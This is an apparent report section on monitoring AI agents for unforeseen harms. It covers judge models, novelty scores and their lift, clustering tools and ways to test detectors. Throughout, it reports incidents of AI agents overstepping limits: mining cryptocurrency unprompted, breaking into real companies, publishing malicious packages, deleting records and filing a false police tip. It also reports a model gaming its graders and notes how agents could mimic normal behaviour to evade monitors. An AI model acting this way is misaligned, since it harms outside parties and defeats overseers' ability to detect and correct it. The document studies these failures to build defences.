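Engineers can also fine-tune a judge by training it further on labeled sessions. In *OpenClawBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this with prompting alone. They collected 31,264 sessions from agents using six models and looked for faults in how the agents worked, even where the final result was correct. The five types of fault include ignoring errors while moving on to riskier actions, and changing data before resolving an important ambiguity. Many of these faults would not cause real damage, though some could.

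They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, and compared it with the original and with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model. The test contained 2,646 sessions, of which 14.8% had a fault. The false-alarm rates below were calculated from the published precision and share of faulty sessions caught.

| Judge | Faults caught | Precision | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, prompted | 81% | 24% | 44% | 0.372 |
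| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81% | 29% | 35% | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 81% | 66% | 7% | 0.729 |

All three caught the same share of faults, so fine-tuning's only advantage was fewer false alarms. The comparison favors the fine-tuned judge because another language model produced both its training labels and the test labels, so the judge could learn how that model labels faults. People checked 300 sessions and agreed with the model's labels on 93% of them.

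A better description closed much of the gap without any training. On the 300 sessions with human labels, adding a written guide to the five types of fault raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.303 to 0.704 for MiniMax-M3. Only 25 of these sessions had a fault, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large. Without the guide, the prompted judges had apparently flagged many sessions that were questionable but didn't meet the definition.

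The fine-tuned judge also worked on an unfamiliar agent. When the researchers excluded one of the six agent models from its training, its F1 on that agent's sessions fell only from 0.793 to 0.767. They didn't exclude a type of fault, which would have been a better test for new kinds of harm. Their data could hardly contain a new kind, because the first round of labeling sent suspicious sessions that fitted none of the five types to a separate review. The judge itself can only answer "normal" or name one of the five. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which also fine-tuned monitors for misbehavior, reports systematic failures to generalize.

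### Where a judge's general knowledge helps

A prompted judge has an advantage over a trained monitor when a harm is unusual but recognizable. For example, it can flag an agent for publishing medical files even if no such case has been recorded. A broad criterion lets it detect more kinds of harm. AlignmentCheck, the judge that remained effective on AgentDojo where detectors trained on AgentDrift failed, compares an agent's actions with the user's request. This can expose theft, sabotage and unauthorized scanning without a rule for each.

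The same knowledge is less useful when the text doesn't look harmful. In Fomin's tests, Llama 3.1 8B acting as a judge caught 86% of requests for harmful content but only 7% of instructions planted in material such as emails. Many planted instructions are ordinary sentences that are attacks only because they come from an outsider.

Changing the judge's instructions raised the share of planted instructions it caught, but also raised its false alarm rate. Among four versions, the lowest share caught was 11%, with false alarms on 1.4% of harmless prompts, and the highest was 93%, with false alarms on 18.9%. The version that caught 93% told the judge to act as a security analyst, and it flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Fomin could compare the four versions only because the test had labeled attacks. For a harm nobody has described, engineers would have to choose the wording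 without knowing how many cases it would miss.

Some harms fall outside even a broad criterion. If a user asks an agent to free up disk space and it deletes old backups, the action serves the user's goal. A judge could still object if the session showed that no other copy existed, but the session won't show this if the agent never checked. A rule requiring the agent to confirm that a second copy exists would let the judge flag deletions made without that check, but someone would have to think of the rule beforehand.

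## Whether novelty is a good sign of danger

A novelty score doesn't require anyone to foresee a harm, but it works only if dangerous sessions are unusual more often than other sessions.

### What a novelty flag adds

Sessions can be new or familiar, and harmless or dangerous, and all four combinations occur. Most are familiar and harmless, like the 557 of 562 harmless test sessions that the graph detector Skynet did not flag. New behavior can be harmless too. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a very good move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that, by the program's estimate, a human would choose about once in 10,000 times.

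An agent that Alibaba was training did something both new and dangerous when it mined cryptocurrency on the company's processors without being asked. Dangerous behavior can also be familiar. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). If those 43 runs were the reference set, such actions would look fairly normal.

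So the existence of new and dangerous sessions doesn't make novelty a good sign of danger. What matters is how many times likelier a dangerous session is to be novel than a session picked at random. Statisticians call this ratio the lift:

lift = P(novel | dangerous) / P(novel)

If half of dangerous sessions and 2% of all sessions are novel, the lift is 0.5/0.02 = 25. By Bayes' rule, a novelty flag multiplies the chance that a session is dangerous by the lift, whatever that chance was before. Here are the four combinations of novel or not and dangerous or not for a million sessions, 100 of them dangerous.

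| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless | 19,950 | 979,950 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

A random session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and a flagged one has a 1 in 400 chance. At five minutes per session, a reviewer would spend about 33 hours on flagged sessions for each dangerous one found, compared with 833 hours on random sessions. This large saving is worth having if the harm is serious and there is time to review sessions before it spreads.

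The same flag would be a bad reason to stop an agent automatically, because 399 of every 400 stops would interrupt harmless work. The absence of a flag is also little reassurance. Half of the 100 dangerous sessions are unflagged, and an unflagged session has a 1 in 19,600 chance of being dangerous, which is still about half the chance for a random session.

The lift cannot exceed 1/P(novel). If 2% of an agent's sessions are novel, the limit is 50. But a general coding agent might do something new in 30% of its sessions, and then even a novelty detector that flagged every dangerous session would have a lift of only 3.3. Novelty is therefore likely to be more informative for an agent with a narrow job.

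Engineers can measure P(novel) by counting flags, but they can't measure P(novel | dangerous) for a harm that has not happened yet. The 50% in this example therefore has to come from past harms of other kinds or from an argument about what dangerous behavior tends to look like.

### Why dangerous behavior might look new

An early argument for treating novelty as a sign of danger comes from Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). It rests on the hypothesis that exploiting a computer's weaknesses requires using the computer abnormally, so a record of normal use should help to reveal break-ins. This method doesn't need a list of known attacks, which is an advantage when attackers keep inventing new ones.

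In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the short sequences of system calls (requests a program makes to the operating system) that standard programs produced in normal use. Several known break-ins then produced sequences missing from this record, which the researchers had built without any examples of break-ins. These programs were a favorable case for detecting danger by novelty, because a program such as a mail server has a narrow job.

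There are further reasons to expect a connection between novelty and danger in agents. Once engineers know about a harm, they usually write a rule against it or train the model to avoid it, so the harms that remain should be newer on average. Agents may also behave worse in situations that nobody tested. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, argue that unpredictable surroundings are the main threat to an agent's reliability in use, because tests before release can cover only a small part of what it will encounter. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

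Odd behavior can also point to a problem elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, a model in training began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The notes themselves did no damage, so a judge looking for harmful actions would have had little reason to object to them. But they were a sign that the model had learned to try to please whoever graded its work, and Anthropic undid three days of training.

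### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Researchers have long tested Denning's hypothesis in network security, with disappointing results. Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why in *Outside the Closed World*. They observed that researchers had published a great deal on anomaly detection, while network operators mostly relied on detectors that looked for known attacks. The title refers to the assumption that anything unlike the normal examples must belong to the other class, in this case attacks. That would be true in a closed world, where the normal examples cover everything normal, but they never do on a real network.

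They gave several reasons for the gap, including the high cost of false alarms and the great variety of harmless traffic. The most relevant one for agents is what they called the semantic gap. A detector reports that some traffic doesn't match the usual profile, but the operator needs to know what the traffic means, and the score doesn't show that. The answer may also depend on local policy, and a detector can't learn an unwritten policy from traffic data. For example, one organization may forbid the same file sharing that another allows.

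Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its examples than things unlike them, and so suits new variants of known attacks better than wholly new ones. Attackers can also make their activity look normal, as Wagner and Soto (2002) showed in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, against a detector descended from the work by Forrest and colleagues. An agent that wanted to avoid attention would have the same incentive. If it succeeded, the lift would fall towards 1, or below 1 if harmless agents took less care to look normal.

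Novelty can still be useful despite this criticism. Sommer and Paxson recommended that researchers choose a narrow task, state which threats they care about and find out why a detector raises its alarms. That advice suits the scheduling agent with a list of known recipients quite well, but it is hard to apply to a general agent because there may be no short statement of what the agent should never do.

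In 2010, a person usually had to work out what an alarm meant. A language model can now read a whole agent session and describe what happened in it, which makes the semantic gap much easier to close, although the description can be wrong.

In their formal framework, Boult and colleagues use the term "nuisance novelty" for, roughly, novelty that a system can detect but that has no real bearing on its task. The change of gravity in their pole-balancing test is an example, because the controller did as well as before and an alarm would have been correct but useless.

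What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. A new handwriting style is a nuisance to a system that reads addresses, but a system for catching forged signatures must detect it. A new calendar tool, a new employee and a new model version with longer sessions would all normally be nuisances to a monitor meant to prevent damage. The same changes might trigger the most valuable alarms if the monitor is meant to show engineers when to retest the agent.

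A company knows about many of these changes in advance because it makes them itself. It could record when it installs a tool and expect the alarms that follow. But simply silencing those alarms would be risky, since a new tool also gives an agent a new way to do harm.

### Harm made of ordinary steps

A detector that scores each step separately finds nothing unusual in a case like the customer-feedback leak. Scoring combinations of steps could help, but it also makes harmless sessions look new. With 20 tools, there are 20 possible single calls, 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples. As the combinations get longer, harmless sessions more often contain one that nobody has recorded, and the maximum lift falls.

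The session was dangerous because private data reached an outside service, no matter how many earlier sessions contained the same steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori's more successful monitor tracked how sensitive the data was, which describes harm rather than novelty.

The harmful combination may be spread across several sessions. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a paper on a tool for studying how people use Anthropic's chatbot, describes a network of automated accounts that used the chatbot to produce spam meant to raise the search rankings of web pages. The individual conversations didn't break the rules and looked like ordinary requests for text. Only the repetition across accounts revealed the network, so the warning sign was too much similarity rather than novelty.

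A team of agents could divide a harmful task, with one collecting data, another compressing it and a third sending it. A monitor that uses a separate reference set for each agent might then classify all three sessions as ordinary.

### Misbehavior too common to stand out

Novelty scores also assume that bad behavior is rare. In 2026, Anthropic tested several of its models on a simulated security exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to in about 30%.

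The table compares these rates with two made-up ones. Its last two columns show an ideal case, in which a detector flags the strangest 2% of each model's runs and as many of those runs as possible are harmful.

| Model | Harmful runs | Highest possible lift | Largest share of harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up model A | 1% | 50 | 100% |
| Made-up model B | 5% | 20 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | 3.3 | 6.7% |
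| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% | 1.25 | 2.5% |

For Mythos 5, harmless runs are the minority, so a real detector might well flag them instead of the harmful ones. The exercise left the models no permitted way to succeed, and Anthropic considers the harmful behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But a company that built its reference set from Mythos 5 runs on similar tasks would record harmful actions as normal, which is an extreme case of a contaminated reference set.

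Flagging more runs would catch more instances of misbehavior, but it wouldn't help much with discovering that the misbehavior happens. If 30% of runs are harmful, ten runs picked at random have a 97% chance of including at least one harmful run. Anyone who reads ordinary runs and knows what to look for can easily find frequent misbehavior, but people who read only the runs that a novelty score selects will miss it.

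Engineers could use a better-behaved model's runs as the reference set. The worse model's harmful actions would probably look unusual next to those runs, but so would its writing style, choice of tools and session length. Most of these differences would not indicate danger.

### What noticed recent incidents

Incidents from 2026 and the years just before give some evidence of what dangerous behavior looks like when it first appears and how people discover it. The sample is biased, because it leaves out incidents nobody noticed and companies choose what to disclose.

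Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four types of unintended action on real websites. Claude models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real damage, though some involved US government sites.

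The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the form for witnesses. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

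Filling in a web form was an ordinary action for this agent. The page was new, but the agent visited random pages, so nearly every session included a new page, and that kind of novelty had a lift of about 1. The consequence was new in a more important sense, since the form put an invented witness statement into police records. To recognize this, a judge would have needed to understand what a homicide tip is for. Language models do understand that, but something would have had to prompt the judge to look.

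Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that they then found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. So the spam label had stopped the tip from misleading investigators, but it had not alerted anyone that an AI agent was writing to the police.

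More serious cases came from security exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, and deleted records.

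Anthropic started looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, when staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that before these incidents it monitored some risky evaluations in real time but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

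Sampling is much better at catching repeated behavior than single events. In a 1% sample, a behavior that occurs in 300 sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs in a single session has a 1% chance.

How new these incidents were is also debatable. Anthropic concluded that they were not a new kind of misalignment. It had already described both habits involved: explaining away inconvenient evidence and pressing on with a task despite possible harm. But the consequences were worse than before, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether the setting was real.

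A novelty score on tool calls would probably have been poor at flagging these runs. Agents in security exercises are supposed to attack things, and attacking a real company takes much the same steps as attacking a simulated one. The decisive difference was whether the target was real, so a simple check for internet access would have been more useful than any comparison with earlier attacks.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The access was a new event, but when a model is supposed to have no connection, any connection is a violation, however many came before it, so identifying one requires no reference set. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a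 central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though a person or a monitor must first notice something and give the order.

In the Alibaba case, the alarm came from a firewall that wasn't monitoring the agent. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on the company's ROME model, reports that the firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal resources and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a normal security problem, such as an outside break-in. When the violations kept returning, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with sessions in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had done this without any instruction to mine.

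Mining cryptocurrency on stolen processor time had been a known threat in network security for years. The only new part was that an agent did it by itself during training, so a monitor for agents might have had no category for it. This suggests that some harms that are unforeseen for agents are well known in another field, and that existing detectors for an action's effects can catch them whatever caused the action. The first alarms in this case were correct, and the delay came mostly from the team blaming the wrong culprit.

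In the Anthropic and Alibaba cases, the first useful sign came from a log review, another company's disclosure or a rule about network traffic. None of the accounts describes a general novelty score providing that sign. This weakens the case for looking first for sessions unlike past ones, though it doesn't prove that a novelty score would have failed, because the companies may not have been running one.

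### A second stage that judges consequences

A novelty flag needs a second stage to establish what happened, including whether the action affected anyone outside the company, whether it was authorized, and whether it can be undone. Flehmig and colleagues propose a design of this type, in which the first layer flags unfamiliar inputs. The second gives a human operator information about the agent's internal workings, so the operator can tell a failure from a successful adaptation and switch to a safe fallback if necessary.

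A novelty score can work well as a first filter before a judge model. In the earlier example of a million sessions, 100 of them dangerous, suppose the novelty score flags 20,000 sessions, including 50 of the dangerous ones. If a judge model then reads the flagged sessions, catching 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 245 sessions, 45 of them dangerous.

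| Method | Dangerous sessions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 50 | 19,950 | 0.25% |
| Judge alone, on every session | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Novelty score, then judge | 45 | About 200 | 18% |

People could check the 245 alarms from the combined system in about 20 hours. But the system catches half as many dangerous sessions as the judge alone, because it doesn't pass familiar sessions to the judge. The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate on strange sessions as on ordinary ones, which seems optimistic.

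The first stage can filter by something other than novelty. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in a second stage. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

For those four incidents, the first stage had a lift of about 52 (481 million divided by 9.2 million), twice that of the hypothetical novelty score. No filter that passes 1.9% of transcripts could have a higher lift. The figure makes the method look better than it is, because Anthropic already knew of the incidents and what they had in common. The first stage would have excluded any incident without internet access. But selecting sessions by what an agent would need to do serious harm, as the scan did, is a sensible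 alternative to selecting them by novelty. Access to the internet, to payment systems or to the only copy of some data can be dangerous whether or not it is unusual.

The second stage can fail too. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents. Those that read the agent's reasoning for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness missed the worst incident, though they caught the others. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's new real-time monitors caught the incidents reliably, and classifiers that ship with one of its products would have blocked two of the three main ones.

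This is a problem for the design by Flehmig and colleagues, which uses information about the agent's workings to explain an alarm. An agent's explanation is useful evidence about its reasons, but it may be wrong about the facts. Anthropic found that separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to take the tool outputs as evidence of a real system when they saw them one at a time, without the earlier session. A second stage might therefore do better if one judge reads only the actions and outputs, and another reads the reasoning. Cases where the two disagree would also be worth investigating. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large scale, and it would cost more.

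Anthropic built the real-time monitors after the incidents, to catch attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. Their success on those incidents shows that engineers can turn a finding into a working safeguard, but it gives little indication of how the monitors would handle the next unforeseen harm. Their great advantage over a review of old transcripts is that they can block an action before it runs.

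Human reviewers can also miss real problems. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some correct automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for too long. These warnings concerned environments rather than agent sessions, but a reviewer who has closed hundreds of false alarms about agents is likely to make the same mistake. Monitors can also detect an attack in a session without detecting whether the agent obeyed it. The second stage therefore has to establish what the agent did, because confirming that the session is unusual only repeats the first stage.

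### Grouping sessions to find unforeseen kinds

Instead of asking whether one session is strange, engineers can group many sessions and ask what the groups contain. Clio, the tool that exposed the spam network, does this in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into lists of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm puts conversations with similar lists into groups.
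4. A language model writes a name and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories.

An analyst can then browse the categories without deciding in advance what to look for. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that the categories reflect what conversations are about, but the test didn't measure how often an analyst would recognize a new kind of harm among them. Real conversations are also messier than synthetic ones.

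Clio also helped to check existing safety classifiers. If it disagreed with a classifier about a group, that pointed to a possible systematic error. The classifiers had flagged harmless material, such as questions about job applications, and had sometimes missed harmful content in translation requests. Groups of similar false alarms showed the team what to fix more clearly than isolated ones would have.

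Grouping has the opposite bias from a novelty score. A behavior has to occur several times to form a group, so common misbehavior is easier to find than a unique disaster. Clio strengthens this bias by withholding groups with too few users or conversations, to protect privacy. A company examining its own agents could lower that minimum, but it would then have many more small groups to read.

Hierarchical summarization preserves more context. *Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic uses it to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarizes each interaction, then summarizes the summaries to describe the overall pattern of use. This suits harms such as click farms, in which automated visitors click on advertisements for money, because each click is harmless alone but thousands of them are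 fraud. The summaries can also include suspicious patterns that are missing from Anthropic's list of harms.

Both methods depend heavily on the first summary. If it reads "the agent cleaned up old files to free disk space", it omits that one of those files was the only backup, and no later step can recover this from the summaries alone. Asking for more detail or asking specifically about irreversible actions helps, but each added question is again a partial description of harm.

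Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, built Docent (2025) specifically for agent transcripts. The tool summarizes each run, lets a researcher search for behavior in plain words, and groups the results. A researcher could search for cases where an agent did something unexpected after an error, then read the groups instead of thousands of transcripts. Transluce used Docent to investigate why agents were failing some security exercises and found that faults in the exercises were part of the reason.

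Such a finding has some bearing on danger, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for other ways to complete it and may go beyond what the testers allow. For this reason, Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise is solvable. A group of sessions with the same broken task could therefore warn researchers before any session ends in damage. A researcher still has to make that connection, since Docent shows patterns but doesn't judge their importance.

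Comparing groups can also expose misbehavior that is too common for an ordinary novelty score to flag. Suppose one model takes a certain shortcut in 30 of 100 runs and another does so in 1 of 100. The shortcut is normal among the first model's runs, but the difference between the models is about six times its standard error, far too large to attribute to chance. The review tool Hodoscope looks for such differences between groups, and people decide which ones matter. The comparison fails if both models misbehave in the same way, which is quite possible when companies train them on similar data and tasks.

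How often a behavior occurs still limits all of these methods. Grouping might have placed the false homicide tip beside the forms that a Claude model submitted to another government website. An analyst might then have recognized a new kind of problem, but only after both agents had pressed "submit".

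## How to test a detector on actions nobody has seen

A company that wants to stop a new kind of harm the first time it happens would want to know in advance how often its detector will miss it. But measuring the miss rate requires examples of dangerous sessions, and none exist for a harm that has never happened. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because ordinary sessions are plentiful.

Reading a sample of the sessions that the detector let through doesn't help much. If it let through a million sessions, and reviewers read 300 of them at random and find nothing harmful, they can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the million are harmful. But there could still be nearly 10,000 harmful sessions.

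Researchers cannot test a detector on actions nobody has seen, so they use substitutes. Good results on any of these substitutes support a narrower claim than "this detector catches new kinds of harm".

### Leaving out a kind of harm or a source of data

Suppose engineers have recordings of ten kinds of harm. They can train a detector on nine kinds, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have left out each kind once. The results measure how well a detector trained on some of the recorded kinds detects another.

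Engineers have to leave the tenth kind of harm out of every step, including choosing features, setting the threshold and writing a judge model's instructions. If an engineer rewrites those instructions after reading examples of payroll theft, payroll theft no longer counts as unseen. Even without such examples, a judge model has some knowledge of theft, because every large language model is trained on text about it. Novelty scores are simpler to test because they don't learn from examples of harm. Engineers can test them on all ten kinds at once, provided nobody used those kinds to choose the settings.

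It matters a great deal how much the tenth kind differs from the other nine. If leaks by email stay in the training data, a test on leaks through a code repository measures whether the detector catches a new variant of a harm it has already seen. *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for research proposals issued by DARPA, the US military's research agency, criticizes tests of open-set classifiers for being similarly narrow. These tests add letters to a collection of digits, or animal species that were missing from training, but they don't change the environment, the task or the goals. A test that adds one new harm to the same simulated office, with the same tools and the same agent, has this weakness too.

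Leaving a data source out of training tests whether the detector has learned features specific to particular benchmarks. Fomin's probes looked nearly perfect until whole collections were left out of their training. But a new source may contain only familiar harms, so a good result there doesn't show that the detector can handle new ones.

The hardest version of the test leaves out a kind of harm and a source together. It needs each kind of harm to appear in several sources, and each source to include harmless sessions. If all the payroll thefts come from one benchmark, a poor result could be due to the theft or to the benchmark. If all the harmless sessions come from somewhere else, as in the test of Skynet, a good result is just as hard to interpret.

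### What zero misses can prove

Suppose a detector catches every dangerous session in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the n sessions are independent, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 sessions, this gives about 1%. A detector with a higher miss rate could still have a perfect test, but it would do so less than 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer when n is large.)

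The limit applies to sessions like those in the test. Suppose the 300 sessions consist of 30 from each of ten kinds of harm, all unseen in training, and the company wants to know about an eleventh kind. The detector may catch either every case of a given kind or none. For example, it may catch every payroll theft because it recognizes payroll files, but miss every case of some other harm. Thirty sessions of one kind then provide no more information about new kinds than one session does, so the test has ten independent trials and the limit is about 26%.

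| What the company wants to know about | Independent trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| More sessions of the same ten kinds, in the same mix | 300 sessions | 1.0% |
| More sessions of one of those kinds | 30 sessions | 9.5% |
| Sessions of a new kind | 10 kinds | 26% |

The 26% limit is for the worst case, in which the detector catches either all or none of each kind. If it catches some of each kind, the real limit is lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from a test with no misses, because it contains no information about how misses cluster.

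Recording more sessions of the same ten kinds, even 3,000 of them, would not lower the 26% limit. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 kinds without a miss, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. If the detector missed one of the ten kinds completely, the limit would rise to 39%. For testing a detector on new kinds, 300 kinds with one session each are therefore far more useful than ten kinds with 30 each, though they take much more work to invent.

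Leaving out one kind at a time produces ten slightly different detectors, whose results are not fully independent because they share most of their training data. The company will presumably release an eleventh detector, trained on all ten kinds, which nobody has tested on a new kind.

Testing many versions of a detector can also make the calculation misleading. A detector with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of missing nothing in 300 sessions. If engineers try 20 such detectors and their misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will miss nothing, and the engineers will want to release that one.

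The most doubtful assumption is that future kinds of harm resemble a random draw from the tested kinds. Developers can only test kinds that somebody has recorded or can imagine and simulate, while future harms will tend to be ones that nobody imagined and that existing safeguards let through. Even 26% may therefore be too optimistic. If a third of future kinds leave no trace in the data the detector reads, it will miss nearly all of that third, however well it did in the test.

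### Behaviors planted by training

Researchers can also deliberately create dangerous behavior by training a model to lie, pursue a hidden goal or respond to a trigger. They then know which sessions are dangerous, and they can test behavior that no real agent has shown. Much of the evidence on detectors that read activations comes from tests like this. Success in such a test is evidence that the detector finds behavior instilled by this kind of training.

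Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a good reason not to claim more. They examined 33 models given extra training on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained on bad advice about subjects such as investing, six kept a word secret, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

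The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens (words or parts of words). Although the texts were unrelated to the extra training, the differences reflected its subject. When the researchers translated the differences into words, the results included "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice.

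They then gave these clues to an AI agent that had to work out what the extra training was about. It identified the general aim more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the details over 30 times better.

The likely cause is that all the training examples shared a theme, so the models learned to favor that theme all the time. When the researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on their training material and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the models learned the planted behavior less well.

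An agent whose bad habits came from broad training would probably not carry such an obvious trace. Minder and colleagues didn't test detectors of dangerous actions, so the size of the effect on such detectors is unknown. It should depend on which harmless sessions the test uses. If they come from the original model, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognizing the extra training. Using harmless sessions from the altered model prevents a detector from relying on the constant part of the trace, because the dangerous sessions contain it too. Engineers could also train another copy of the model on something narrow but harmless, such as correct baking advice, and count how many of its sessions the detector flags.

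Tests that don't involve activations have a related problem. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23%, depending on how they produced the stand-in behavior.

### Surprises from outsiders

Engineers who invent their own test cases tend to invent ones their detector was built to handle. DARPA criticized earlier research on novelty for this, and designed its SAIL-ON program to separate inventing the tests from building the detectors. The program began in November 2019 and was to run until 2023, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Want to teach an AI novelty*. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, it aimed to move AI beyond tasks with rigid rules because conditions in the field change constantly.

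Some teams built software that changes a familiar setting, such as a board game, in unexpected ways. Other teams built AI systems that each had to notice and cope with such changes in several settings. A government team checked the results. The changes had to be hard to predict for both the AI systems and their builders, so DARPA preferred that the software generate changes rather than pick them from a long prepared list.

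In one of DARPA's examples, sevens become wild cards partway through a poker game. The test tracks whether the system has noticed the change after one hand, two hands and so on, and separately tracks how well it plays. The same measure would suit an agent monitor. A detector that needs 20 harmful sessions before it reacts may be good enough for spam, but it is useless against an agent that deletes the only backup.

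Surprises also differ in how much they matter. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tested 30 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, under 20 changes to the payoffs. It also tested ten poker strategies under five rule changes. The players were not told of the changes, which ranged from harmless rescalings of the payoffs to a complete reversal of the incentives. Some changes severely disrupted the results. An average across all of them depends heavily on how many are mild, so separate results for each change are more informative.

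SAIL-ON was about novelty in general, and most of its surprises were not dangerous. To test an agent monitor this way, an outside team would have to invent kinds of harm, record sessions of them, and keep them secret until the developers had frozen the detector. Given the arithmetic above, the team should aim for many kinds of harm, with a few sessions of each.

Good results would show that the detector can catch harms its developers didn't foresee. But the tests are still limited to harms that the outsiders thought of, and outsiders who read the same papers as the developers may think of much the same ones. SAIL-ON didn't fully avoid this problem, because both groups of teams worked on a shared list of types of novelty. The developers therefore knew roughly what sort of surprise to expect, though not which one. Each surprise can also be used only once, because the developers will fix whatever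 it exposed.

### Replaying past incidents

Testing a detector on real incidents avoids relying on what test designers can imagine. Engineers take the detector as it was on a certain date and run it on records of incidents that happened later, so nobody has tuned it to catch them.

The freeze must cover the threshold, the reference set and any written instructions. If the detector contains a language model, that model's training data must also end before the incident, because a later model may have been trained on news reports about it. If the detector uses activations, the company must have kept the weights of the agent's model so that it can run the old record through that model again.

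There are also very few serious incidents. A frozen detector that caught all of four independent incidents could still have a miss rate of up to 53%. Somebody noticed every incident on record, so these incidents are probably easier to detect than the harms that matter most.

AISI handled this last problem carefully when it counted how often models cheated in its evaluations. It estimated its monitor's miss rate on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, and presented the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. The estimated miss rate could also be too low, because people are more likely to find conspicuous cheating.

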